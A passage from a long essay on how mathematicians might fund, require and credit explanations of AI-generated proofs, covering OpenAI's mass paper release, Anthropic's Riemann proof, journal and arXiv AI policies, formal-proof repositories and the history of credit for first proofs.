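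The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) issued a much more hostile statement the next day. It wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice. It called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

AHM is right that OpenAI cited the group's advice while rejecting its opening request, much as Hairer had feared. Its other point is a good argument against charging readers, since people don't usually owe anything for work they didn't order. But it goes too far in denying that the release advances mathematics at all, because a correct proof of an open conjecture is progress even if it is badly written. If mathematicians followed AHM's advice fully, OpenAI would also lose contact with many of the people best able to tell it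 what was wrong with the papers.

### Fifteen million dollars

Funding followed on 15 October, when the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that has long funded mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation will choose among proposals, including those for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can examine AI results and work out standards for reviewing them. Its president, David Spergel, said that the mathematical community must lead these discussions. The arrangement is close to what AGMAI had asked for, since the companies contribute but an existing nonprofit awards the grants.

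The $15 million is smaller than it looks because it includes resources as well as money. OpenAI is giving $5 million and will also supply models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes money, computing and access to Claude. The remaining $5 million presumably comes from the foundation, in which case a charity is providing a third of the funding that AGMAI wanted from the companies.

The $15 million pledge seems about the right size for explaining one large release of papers. In the earlier cost example, a mathematician needed 50 hours to understand a proof and another 190 to explain it well. At $50 an hour, that comes to $12,000 a paper, or about $8.7 million for all 722 papers from October. This is only a rough guide because the hours are invented. However, the pledge may have to cover more than that release. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis before the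 end of October, and the Riemann proof appeared in November. The companies' tools and computing will also go to researchers in other basic sciences.

### The unit distance proof and its companion

OpenAI had handled a smaller release better in May, when its model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of points has 180 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart, and 288 if the grid is shrunk until a knight's move in chess is one unit long. Erdős conjectured that, as the number of points grows, no arrangement can do much better than a grid with a well-chosen spacing.

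The model found one that does. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model worked through hundreds of pages of logic and calculation and built a more elaborate grid from a higher-dimensional lattice. The lattice's symmetries allow many more pairs of points to be the same distance apart.

That outline was not enough for anyone who wanted to use the method. Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper with a "human-digested" version of the proof, so other readers didn't have to start from the model's text. The people who examined the result were unusually well prepared. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, had once tried to disprove the conjecture, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes him as impressed by the result.

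OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that by August the proof had already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. The company has an obvious interest in thinking so, and a famous problem would have attracted attention anyway. But further work is what you would expect if the companion paper helped readers understand the proof.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had found the result. The historian Rodrigo Ochigame complained that it had withheld the prompts, the training data and the amount of computing used, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026). In October the company did almost the reverse, publishing estimates of the computing and the number of attempts alongside papers that experts struggled to read. Software can easily collect records in bulk, but companion papers need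 several experts in the subject with time to spare, and OpenAI could hardly have found enough of them for 372 families of results in a few weeks.

### What other releases include

There is no standard set of materials to publish with AI-produced results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that, for its ten results in August, OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts, model-written walkthroughs of the reasoning, and Lean certificates for all ten. These results were better verified than the October release, in which more than half of the main results had no Lean version. The difference may just be that ten results are much easier to prepare than several hundred.

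Anthropic's practice also varies. It released its 3-SAT algorithm with a paper and a short process record, but released the Riemann proof with only a short note and Lean code.

Google DeepMind's best-known mathematical results used to be its medal-level performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions. Nobody needed to ask who should interpret them, because the people who set the problems already had solutions. In November 2025, a team that included Terence Tao reported trying 67 research problems with the company's AlphaEvolve system, which writes and improves programs that search for mathematical constructions. The team discussed the system's failures as well as its successes, and readers could ask the four named authors about both. The team had chosen a manageable number of problems and worked on them alongside the system, rather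 than trying to decipher finished results afterwards.

### Who counts as the producer?

AGMAI wrote its rules for AI companies, but the company isn't always the only party that could pay for interpretation. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) attributes the Riemann proof to Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic and used its tool, Claude. Alpöge could be asked to pay because he put his name to the result, but in this case it's reasonable for Anthropic to pay, since it can more easily afford to and also benefits from the publicity.

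Who should pay is much less clear when the user has no connection with the company. OpenAI says that the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service. When a model that good goes on sale, a student with a subscription will be able to produce a similar result over a weekend. She can't pay $12,000 to have someone interpret it. Charging the company instead would be unfair, because it only supplied the tool, though a small levy on subscriptions might be fair if AI proofs were burdening everyone else.

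Making companies pay for interpretation could also lead them to withhold results. If a proof costs $200 to find and $12,000 to explain, the duty to explain it makes publishing about 60 times as expensive. A company would still announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the publicity is worth far more than the explanation costs, but it might not publish a minor lemma. AHM might regard that as a good outcome, but anyone who needed the lemma would disagree. It therefore makes sense to require a tidy paper and a record for every result, and to tie larger payments to importance, as AGMAI does.

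### Leaving it to readers

If the company has given away a correct proof, you could argue that it has done enough and that the people who want to understand the proof should pay, because they benefit most and know which results they care about. This would also avoid spending 190 hours interpreting a paper that nobody will read. Mathematicians have already done a lot of this work for each other, and some of them enjoy it. The computer scientist who gave up on a machine's proof and found his own got a slightly stronger theorem.

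Readers also pay for explanations when they buy textbooks. Suppose 100 people want to understand one of the October proofs, and a mathematician would charge $12,000, or $120 each, to work it out and write it up. The explanation would save each of them 38 hours, worth $1,900 at $50 an hour, so all of them should be happy to pay.

If 100 readers want an explanation of a proof, they probably won't pay for it, because anyone who has the text can send a copy to the others, and each would do better to wait for someone else to buy it. The same problem arises if they do the work themselves. A reader who has spent 50 hours understanding the proof has little reason to spend another 190 helping the other 99 unless she expects something in return. When interpretation is left to readers, then, many people tend to work through the same proof separately, or they all give up. A textbook can get around the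 problem if thousands of students need it, but few new theorems have that many readers.

### Public and charitable money

A government or charity can pay for the explanation once and let everyone read it. This is the usual solution for things that are worth having but hard to sell, and it fits mathematics well because a theorem may later be useful to people who had never heard of it. A funder with no stake in the AI companies can also pay to explain results that bring no publicity.

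Some of the necessary institutions already exist. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a workshop in October 2025 where mathematicians spent a week teaching partial differential equations to Lean. Two institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation ran it, and one of them, the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, had opened the month before. An institute like this could hold a similar workshop on an AI-generated proof. The Leiden Declaration, guidelines that mathematicians and others published in June, asked for more public funding, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

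Charities have also funded AI for mathematics, though not mainly to understand its results. UCLA reports that the AI for Math Fund has announced $18 million in grants of up to $1 million each, and that the first 29 projects are meant to build systems that help with mathematical discovery and research. The $18 million is slightly more than the whole Simons effort. Some of these tools may make proofs easier to understand, but others will add to the number of proofs that people have yet to read.

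The obvious objection to public funding is that the company gets the publicity while the public pays to interpret its results. A less obvious one is that the company also influences what mathematicians work on, even if it has no say in the grants. Without the October release, a grant to interpret one of its papers might have gone to someone with a question of her own. Over several hundred papers, the company's choice of test problems starts to determine how public money is spent.

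Funders can limit this by paying people and letting them choose what to read. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that funding agencies give priority to students and early-career mathematicians, and that the mathematics community guide any partnership with companies. A two-year fellowship would let a young number theorist study the Riemann proof if she thought it worthwhile, and drop it if she found something better. But she might drop a proof that many other people were waiting for.

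Grants are also slow. The Simons Foundation and most public agencies award them based on proposals. The Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) opened on 19 October, with applications due by 1 December. Six weeks is quick for a grant programme, but in that time Alpöge released his proof and other people checked it, shortened it and published several guides. Grants are better suited to the slower work that remains, such as proving Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses in a form people can read.

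### An AI system that explains on demand

The cheapest option may be for readers to ask an AI system when they get stuck. Nobody has to guess in advance how many readers a paper will have, and no money is spent explaining papers that nobody reads. The system can also adapt its explanation to each reader. Thurston's topologists and analysts needed very different explanations of the same proof, and a writer has to choose between such audiences or include material that bores one of them.

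This approach still takes a lot of reading time. In the earlier example, one good explanation cut the total for 100 readers from 5,000 hours to about 1,400. To do as well without a shared text, AI help would have to cut each reader's time from 50 hours to about 14. That may be possible, but the AI's improvised answers would have to be nearly as good as a text that a mathematician spent weeks writing.

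There is also a conflict of interest. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow OpenAI's paper, she turned to OpenAI's own model for help. A company that releases badly written papers and sells the tool that explains them could earn money from its bad writing. It would be unfair to suppose that OpenAI planned this, and the amounts must be trivial next to its other sales, but the company still has less to lose from a confusing paper than its readers do.

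Free access removes part of this problem. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a programme that has given researchers free Claude credits since May 2025, and the company also sells scientists a discounted plan. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide tools to recipients of Simons grants. Credits may be as useful as cash to a mathematician who wants to read one paper. But they don't pay a postdoc's rent, and they probably cost the company less than their listed price, so a funder should be wary of counting a million dollars of credits as a million dollars in cash.

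Readers still can't easily tell whether the AI has described the right proof. If 100 people ask about the same lemma in private, the AI may mislead several of them in different ways without the others finding out. Readers could publish the most useful answers next to the paper and have an expert check them against the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found this kind of checking very time-consuming even with an AI's help, so the expert would need to be paid.

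## Explanation as a condition of publication

A journal can get an explanation without paying for one by refusing to publish a result until its producer explains the result. Archives and shared libraries can do the same.

The main reason for such a rule is that there are too few expert readers. Tao warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI systems produce proofs faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. Signs of this appeared well before OpenAI's October release. In June, Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. By August, an online database of Erdős's problems contained dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of these, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters had admitted they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

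The argument for the rule has four steps:

1. Experts can't read everything, so time spent on one result is time lost to another.
2. Journals, archives and shared libraries largely determine which results experts look at.
3. A producer who doesn't understand a result can't explain it.
4. So if these institutions require an explanation, they will keep out results that nobody has understood, and experts can spend their time on the rest.

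A crude filter can be better than none when referees can't read every paper. In an invented example, 200 papers arrive in a month, 20 of them are worth an expert's time, and referees can read only 20. If they choose at random, they will find about two good papers. If a rule first keeps out 150 of the weak papers, they will find about eight. Even if the rule also wrongly keeps out five good papers, they will find six or seven.

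The third step is the weakest, because a producer who understands nothing can ask a model to write the explanation. Tao describes a test of this kind of writing run by First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never been online. Experts refereed the answers to its second batch for correctness and exposition. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The models were publicly available in May. A decent write-up therefore no longer proves that a person understood the result, and a rule's value depends on what sort of explanation it requires.

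### What the rules demand

A working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the software and computing they used in a dedicated section of each paper. It also says that responsibility for the correctness and adequacy of the arguments, and for complete and accurate citations, "remains exclusively with the human authors".

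The declaration is much less definite about explanations. The group suggests that professional organisations' standards "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools". It lists this as one of several options, along with formal verification and outside review before submission.

Tao proposed a much stricter test in August, in a comment on the declaration's advice about attribution. It requires authors to "convincingly demonstrate that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk" that is correct and credits the right people. If they can't, he thinks the result should not be published. He adds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. He calls this a rule of thumb, and the major journals' rules don't go as far.

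The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require a declaration of AI use in every manuscript. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe the contribution and specify where it appears in the paper. This is a clever demand because it restores some of the information referees lose when AI writing makes every step look equally easy. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, including its citations.

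The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets similar rules for the society's journals. Authors must declare any use of AI, even to improve the language, and the journal can ask for more details. Referees may not upload a manuscript to an AI tool, which rules out one way of saving their time. For proofs that rely on a computer, the society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to make commented code available, written so that an interested person can readily check that it does what they claim.

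Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a preprint server whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. Authors must report significant use of AI tools, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however the text was produced. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who plainly haven't checked a model's output, after which their papers must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue (quoted in The Aperiodical). Examples of such evidence include citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

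The existing rule closest to Tao's is for code. Anyone proposing an addition to Mathlib must be able to vouch for all of it and understand everything an AI wrote. The maintainers warn that a contribution may otherwise have "negative value to the community", because its author expects other people to do the real work. They had just under 2,000 proposed changes waiting in September 2025. They also wrote that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of their standards, though this may no longer be true of the newest models. In the rustc-dev-guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, the Rust programming language's compiler team likewise asks contributors to understand and be able to explain their own changes.

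Alpöge's Riemann proof shows how much these rules differ. He disclosed that Claude had done much of the work, and he could safely vouch for the theorem because Lean had checked it. With a proper paper and citations, he might have satisfied the *Annals*' rules on AI without understanding the whole argument. He would have failed Tao's test on the day of the release, and also Mathlib's rule.

### Text, talks, questions and names

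| What the author must do | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exposition | Releases that consist only of code or a bare answer | Text that a model wrote and the author doesn't understand | Little to produce with AI, but many hours to referee |
| Give an expert-level talk | Authors who can't describe the main idea or say where it came from | Rehearsed talks, and errors in details too small for an hour | Days of preparation, and the audience's time |
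| Answer experts' questions | Authors who have memorised a script | Mistakes nobody thinks to ask about | Experts' time, all at once |
| Put a name to the result | Anonymous submissions, and ones whose producer won't stand behind them | People who sign what they haven't understood | Almost nothing until something goes wrong |

Questions are the best test of understanding. As a student, Lance Fortnow could probably have got through a prepared talk on Håstad's manuscript, but he had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

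These sessions needn't take long. If five experts each spend 90 minutes listening to an author and questioning her, that takes seven and a half hours of expert time, compared with the 50 hours that one reader needed to understand a proof in the earlier cost example. The experts won't have checked the proof, but they will know whether she can help them with it. Sessions for all 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release would have taken about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of one expert's work. The company would also have had to find people who could answer the experts' questions.

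An author could also demonstrate her understanding in a recorded talk, which is cheaper than travelling to give one in person. Tao lists a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, *Mathematical Discourse*, among the projects that already exist. But viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions, and a model could have written the script.

A signature is reliable only to the extent that the penalty for misusing it deters the signer. A year's ban from arXiv could badly damage a doctoral student's career, but someone who posts one sensational proof and never intends to post another has little to lose. A formal proof also makes it safe to sign for a theorem's correctness without understanding the theorem at all.

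### Good writing as a sign of good work

Editors used to learn something about a paper from how well its author wrote. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether editors still can, using 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify papers written with AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, noted how its word choices differed from the human authors', and looked for the same patterns in newer abstracts.

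The researchers measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with it. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

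The study doesn't show that AI made the papers worse, since authors with weak results may simply have relied on it more. Eighteen months is also a short time to get a mathematics paper published, so the measure of quality is particularly doubtful in mathematics. Long words and sentences are signs of sophistication rather than clarity, so the study found that impressive prose has become a bad sign in AI-assisted papers, not that clear explanations are worthless.

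Mathematicians had also been slower than others to write with AI. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, but no more than 9% in mathematics. Both studies predate the models that produced the results of 2026. Those models write better, so prose quality is probably even less informative now.

Checking for obvious carelessness won't replace requiring an explanation. The Next Web reports a study that found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, and in one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Even at the 2026 rate, a check for fake references would pass more than 99% of papers, including any whose author understood nothing but had looked up the citations. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that arXiv may be unable to police even this rule at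 scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

A written explanation is still worth requiring because readers need it, even if it tells an editor little about the author.

### Delays and exclusions

The mathematician David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the working group puts the culture of mathematics ahead of its progress. He quotes its remark that preserving the declaration's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". That remark is about choosing AI tools, and whether a smaller or non-proprietary one would do, so it isn't an argument for holding back finished proofs. But Tao's test could delay finished proofs. If Alpöge had withheld his proof until he could give an expert-level talk on it, mathematicians might have waited months or years to learn that a century of conditional theorems was true.

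In September, Levent Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* replies that it assumes no such thing and asks only that acceptance wait for the explanation. How much that wait would hinder readers depends on what "published" means. A journal already takes months to referee a long paper, and readers can use the result in the meantime if it is available elsewhere, so a delay in acceptance would make little difference to them. If an archive applied the same rule to everything it posted, they might not see the proof at all.

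Bachman asks a harder question about proofs that nobody will ever be able to explain. He imagines that the shortest proof of a central conjecture is 10 billion lines long. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take about 317 years. He complains that the declaration offers no guidance on whether mathematicians should reject such a proof if a machine has verified it.

Tao's test would exclude fewer of these proofs than it seems to. A speaker can give a good talk on the four-colour theorem by explaining the plan of the proof without going through its cases. The same could be true of a ten-billion-line proof if most of it is a search. The test would exclude a proof with no plan that anyone could describe. A journal could reasonably decline such a proof because its readers would have no explanation to read, although the theorem would still be true and someone might need it.

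### Honesty, time and status

In *Discussion* (November 2025), Buzzard, Rute and colleagues debated a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl that AI-generated text should count as a proof only once someone has both communicated it in ordinary language and verified it formally. She defended this as a deliberately higher standard than for human proofs, where somebody can often fill a gap and even a mistaken proof often turns out to be of a true theorem. She argued that as mathematical writing gets easier to produce, some of the burden should move from readers back to authors.

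Timothy Chow replied that no clean line separates human and AI proofs. He had served on a prize committee that honoured a proof about a counting problem in combinatorics. The proof relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code is secret, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a crucial component. He asked whether Riehl's rule would have disqualified it as a real proof.

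He also pointed out that strict rules for AI reward lying. If admitting to using a model means months of work with a proof assistant, most people will keep quiet. Jason Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a model and didn't want to admit it because he feared people would look down on him.

Disclosure figures suggest that he is typical. Nair (2026), in *Publisher AI Policies Have Changed. Your Disclosure Practices Probably Haven't*, cites a study in which about 70% of journals had an AI policy, but only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023, or about one in 1,000, explicitly disclosed using AI. The samples aren't directly comparable, but Liang and colleagues' estimates imply that the share of papers that used AI is many times higher.

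Journals could avoid both of the problems Chow raises by requiring all authors to answer questions about their papers. Nobody would then gain by hiding a model's help, and editors wouldn't have to decide whether a Mathematica notebook counts as AI. Authors who found their own proofs should pass easily. Questioning everyone would take more expert time than a rule that covered only AI papers, so a journal might question authors only when it was otherwise ready to accept their paper.

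A universal test could still favour people with time and connections. A well-known professor can find an audience for a talk more easily than a teacher who does mathematics in the evenings. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose will rely on the author's reputation and university instead. arXiv took a step in that direction on 21 January, when it began requiring first-time posters to get an endorsement from an established author in their own field (Jones, 2026). The chair of its editorial council said this was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

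AI writing tools have mainly helped people whom the old system put at a disadvantage. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they started using AI, depending on the archive. The increase was 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A live examination in English would reduce that gain. Editors could limit this effect by accepting questions and answers in other languages or in writing, though an author who answers in writing can also get the answers from a model.

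A formal proof greatly helps outsiders, because an unknown author who has one at least doesn't have to persuade anyone that her theorem is true.

### Companies with their own websites

Journals can't impose conditions on papers that aren't submitted to them. OpenAI put its October papers in its own GitHub repository, and Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample on X. The Leiden group wants professional organisations to insist on peer-reviewed outlets, and accepts press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. But it concedes that mathematicians have no role in companies' decisions comparable to their role in public policy. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof's 2024 competition results in a peer-reviewed journal.

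Some existing rules push companies towards publishing on their own sites. arXiv limits each author to two new submissions a month, so one person would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. To post them all in October, the company would have needed 361 people, each willing to take full responsibility for two papers. Mathematicians might think that a very good reason to keep the limit, but because of it OpenAI couldn't easily have used the archive that most of them read.

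AI companies and their employees still have reasons to publish in journals. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't pay its prize for a proof that hasn't appeared in a qualifying publication, and mathematicians who work for AI companies may one day want university jobs. This gives a journal some influence over whether a company eventually explains a result, but hardly any over the announcement, which brings the company most of its publicity.

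### A quick check and a secret method

The Jacobian counterexample is a good test of the rule because anyone can check it by hand in minutes. Alpöge could have given a correct talk about it on the first day by doing the calculation in front of an audience, but he might not have been able to say why such a map exists. If he had followed a strict reading of Tao's test and withheld the formula until he could explain it, other people couldn't have found the explanation within about a day, as they did.

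The argument for requiring explanations is that unexplained results waste readers' time. That argument doesn't apply when a reader can check a result faster than she could read an explanation of it, so a short counterexample should be publishable without one.

The same is true of some results in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a smaller improvement in attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green compares the two results in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch the attack recover keys and forge signatures. The AES result is a subtle reduction in the work an attack requires, which you can't confirm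 just by running a program. A Lean proof could help, but Green points out that experts would still have to check the theorem's wording.

Anthropic published both attacks in detail, since neither affected any system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they have also restricted access to the findings, and they name no affected algorithm and give no exact dates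 of discovery.

Nobody could fully explain the Riemann proof when it came out, but these companies presumably can explain their attacks and have decided not to. A good explanation of how to break a widely used code is also a set of instructions for breaking it. Requiring the companies to publish an explanation before they could say anything would have been a mistake, because they would have had to choose between publishing the instructions and giving no warning.

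Their silence also has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief objects that two AI companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only people who know where the internet's encryption is weak. Outsiders also can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate statement that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

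The companies could give outsiders some evidence without revealing the method. If an attack is practical, independent cryptographers could create a new key and ask the company to break it. Success would show that the attack works without explaining how, just as the two factors of a 300-digit number can be checked without knowing how they were found. But the test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work if the attack is still too slow to carry out. That may be the case, since the companies say there is no immediate threat.

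They could also publish a hash of each paper, a short string that anyone with the full text can calculate but that doesn't reveal its contents. When they released the papers, readers could recalculate the hashes and confirm that the text already existed in December 2026. A few outside experts could read the papers now under a confidentiality agreement and vouch for them under their own names.

None of this justifies keeping the methods secret forever. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to new encryption without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027. They also say American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so somebody else may find the same attacks. The reasons for secrecy will weaken as more systems switch, but they won't disappear at once, because an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages could still read them. The companies could at least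 commit to a date for reviewing the decision.

### A separate place for unexplained proofs

Journals could more easily justify requiring explanations if correct but unexplained proofs could be published elsewhere. The Lean programmers Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a library for such proofs, called "merely true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, quotes their plan in full. The library would automatically accept, without human review, any file that compiled without errors, gaps or new axioms, as long as it came from an account with an identifiable owner. It would not require documentation or elegant proofs.

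This way, Mathlib's maintainers don't have to review AI-generated code that doesn't meet their standards, and anyone who wants only the theorem can still get it. The owner's name provides some protection against vandalism, though the owner doesn't have to understand what she uploads.

Two other projects already exist. Tao announced *Palomar* as a registry of mathematics verified in Lean, to help readers who don't know Lean well enough to tell whether a project proves what its author claims. It records fixed snapshots of code that people keep elsewhere rather than storing a unified library. Lean Pool accepts only completed formalizations, whether by people or by AI. It stores and maintains them, and provides search tools and documentation.

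A separate repository resolves most of the objections about delay and exclusion. The five good papers that the rule wrongly kept out in the earlier example could go there if they had formal proofs, without taking any of the referees' time. Someone would still have to read each formal statement, but that usually takes far less time than refereeing a paper.

Labelling a result matters as much as storing it. A reader can't tell from "Verified in Lean" whether there is an exposition, who wrote it, or whether any person can answer questions about the proof. Anthropic's note that people understood "some parts" of its 3-SAT paper is a good model for what a label could include. The label would also need a date, because this information can change quickly. A label on the Riemann proof would have been out of date within two weeks, because Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof by then.

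These repositories wouldn't help with a result that has neither an explanation nor a certificate. An editor has good reason to turn away such a paper until its producer supplies one or the other, because otherwise an expert would have to check whether the result is right.

Verified proofs also need upkeep. Lean and Mathlib change often, and code that compiled last year may not compile now. Under the "merely true" plan, the library would delete every file that stopped working after an update, in the hope that AI agents would repair and restore them. thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. He would rather keep each broken theorem, with a marker in place of its proof, until an AI repaired it. Until then, anyone who had relied on the theorem would be in an awkward position. A person who understood the proof could work out what had gone wrong and fix it,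 but nobody understands these proofs.

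## Credit for finding a result and credit for explaining it

A library like "merely true" could fill up with correct proofs that nobody understands. A mathematician might need months to understand one of them. A grant could pay her salary for that time, but she also needs credit to get her next job, and mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first.

### Why the first proof counts for so much

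Credit for a theorem goes to the first person to make a complete proof public, and a dated preprint usually shows who that was. People who prove the same theorem independently at about the same time share the credit, as Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin do for the prime number theorem, which both proved in 1896. Someone who finds a nicer proof ten years later gets much less credit, and someone who only explains the existing proof usually gets even less.

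This convention gives people a strong reason to publish. In the 1530s Niccolò Tartaglia could solve a kind of cubic equation that almost no one else could, and he kept his method secret because it helped him win public problem-solving contests. Gerolamo Cardano persuaded him to reveal it and promised not to tell anyone, but printed it in 1545. Today Tartaglia would probably post the method as a preprint right away to get credit for it.

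A first proof is also easy for outsiders to judge. A hiring committee may not be able to tell whether a new definition is deep, but it can find out whether a candidate has solved a problem that others had failed to solve. Bessis argues that this worked well while people found the proofs, because solving a big conjecture was hard-to-fake evidence of a new idea. He considers his best work to be two definitions in the preprint he never submitted, but a more tedious paper, which used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, permanently raised his standing.

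The convention penalises authors who stop to explain. Buckmaster and Alpöge were still trying to make their proofs about fluids readable when OpenAI heard about them, and they ended up releasing the papers half-finished.

### A theorem at the bottom of the last slide

Bessis thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote up. In his April 2026 essay, he recalls that it came to him one morning in Lausanne as he prepared his last invited conference talk. He had already left academia to found a machine-learning company and knew he wouldn't have time to write a proper proof, so he added the result as a remark on his final slide. He hoped that some bright young mathematician would work it out and that people might even name the theorem after Bessis.

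Bessis now calls it stupid to have claimed the result, because doing so "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". A young mathematician who wrote up the proof would have done all the work, but the theorem would still have been credited to Bessis. If he had said nothing, she might have found the theorem herself, and if he had posed it as a question, she would have got the credit for answering it.

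Other people did fill in the groundwork for his unsubmitted preprint, which is partial evidence against his view. But their book covered a whole theory, which gave them plenty of work to take credit for.

Bessis sees the same problem in a dispute over formal proofs. Math Inc, an AI company, produced a Lean version of the theorems on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. Mathlib's community had been working on this for years. According to Bessis, the company drew on their insights, stopped communicating, and then announced that it had finished. The 200,000 lines of code verify the theorems but lack the clean, general definitions that would let other people build on them. Someone could still supply those definitions, but Bessis thinks there is no longer any reward for doing so. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, advised young people to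 choose "less shiny projects that are less likely to be destroyed". He wrote this soon after the announcement, when people were angry, so it is weak evidence that nobody will tidy up the code.

AI also offers a solution to Bessis's original difficulty. He says that if he were still doing research, an easy first project would be to have an AI formalize the theorem from his slide. Such work should make claimed but unproved theorems rarer, though theorems that a machine has proved and nobody has explained are becoming much more common.

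### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

Bessis's complaint about incentives is at least 33 years old. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) worried about people who announced results based on intuition and left the proofs to others. They observed that mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result. Mathematicians treat "verifying a conjecture of X" as an achievement but "filling in the details of a theorem by X" as a chore. Rigorous mathematicians therefore avoid any subject where someone has made a big claim, and the subject becomes what Jaffe and Quinn call a dead area.

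This had happened to Jaffe himself. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that he was trying to prove with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. Two years later no proof had appeared, so the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors without a full proof to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to accept that "a major share of credit" would go to whoever supplied the rigorous proof.

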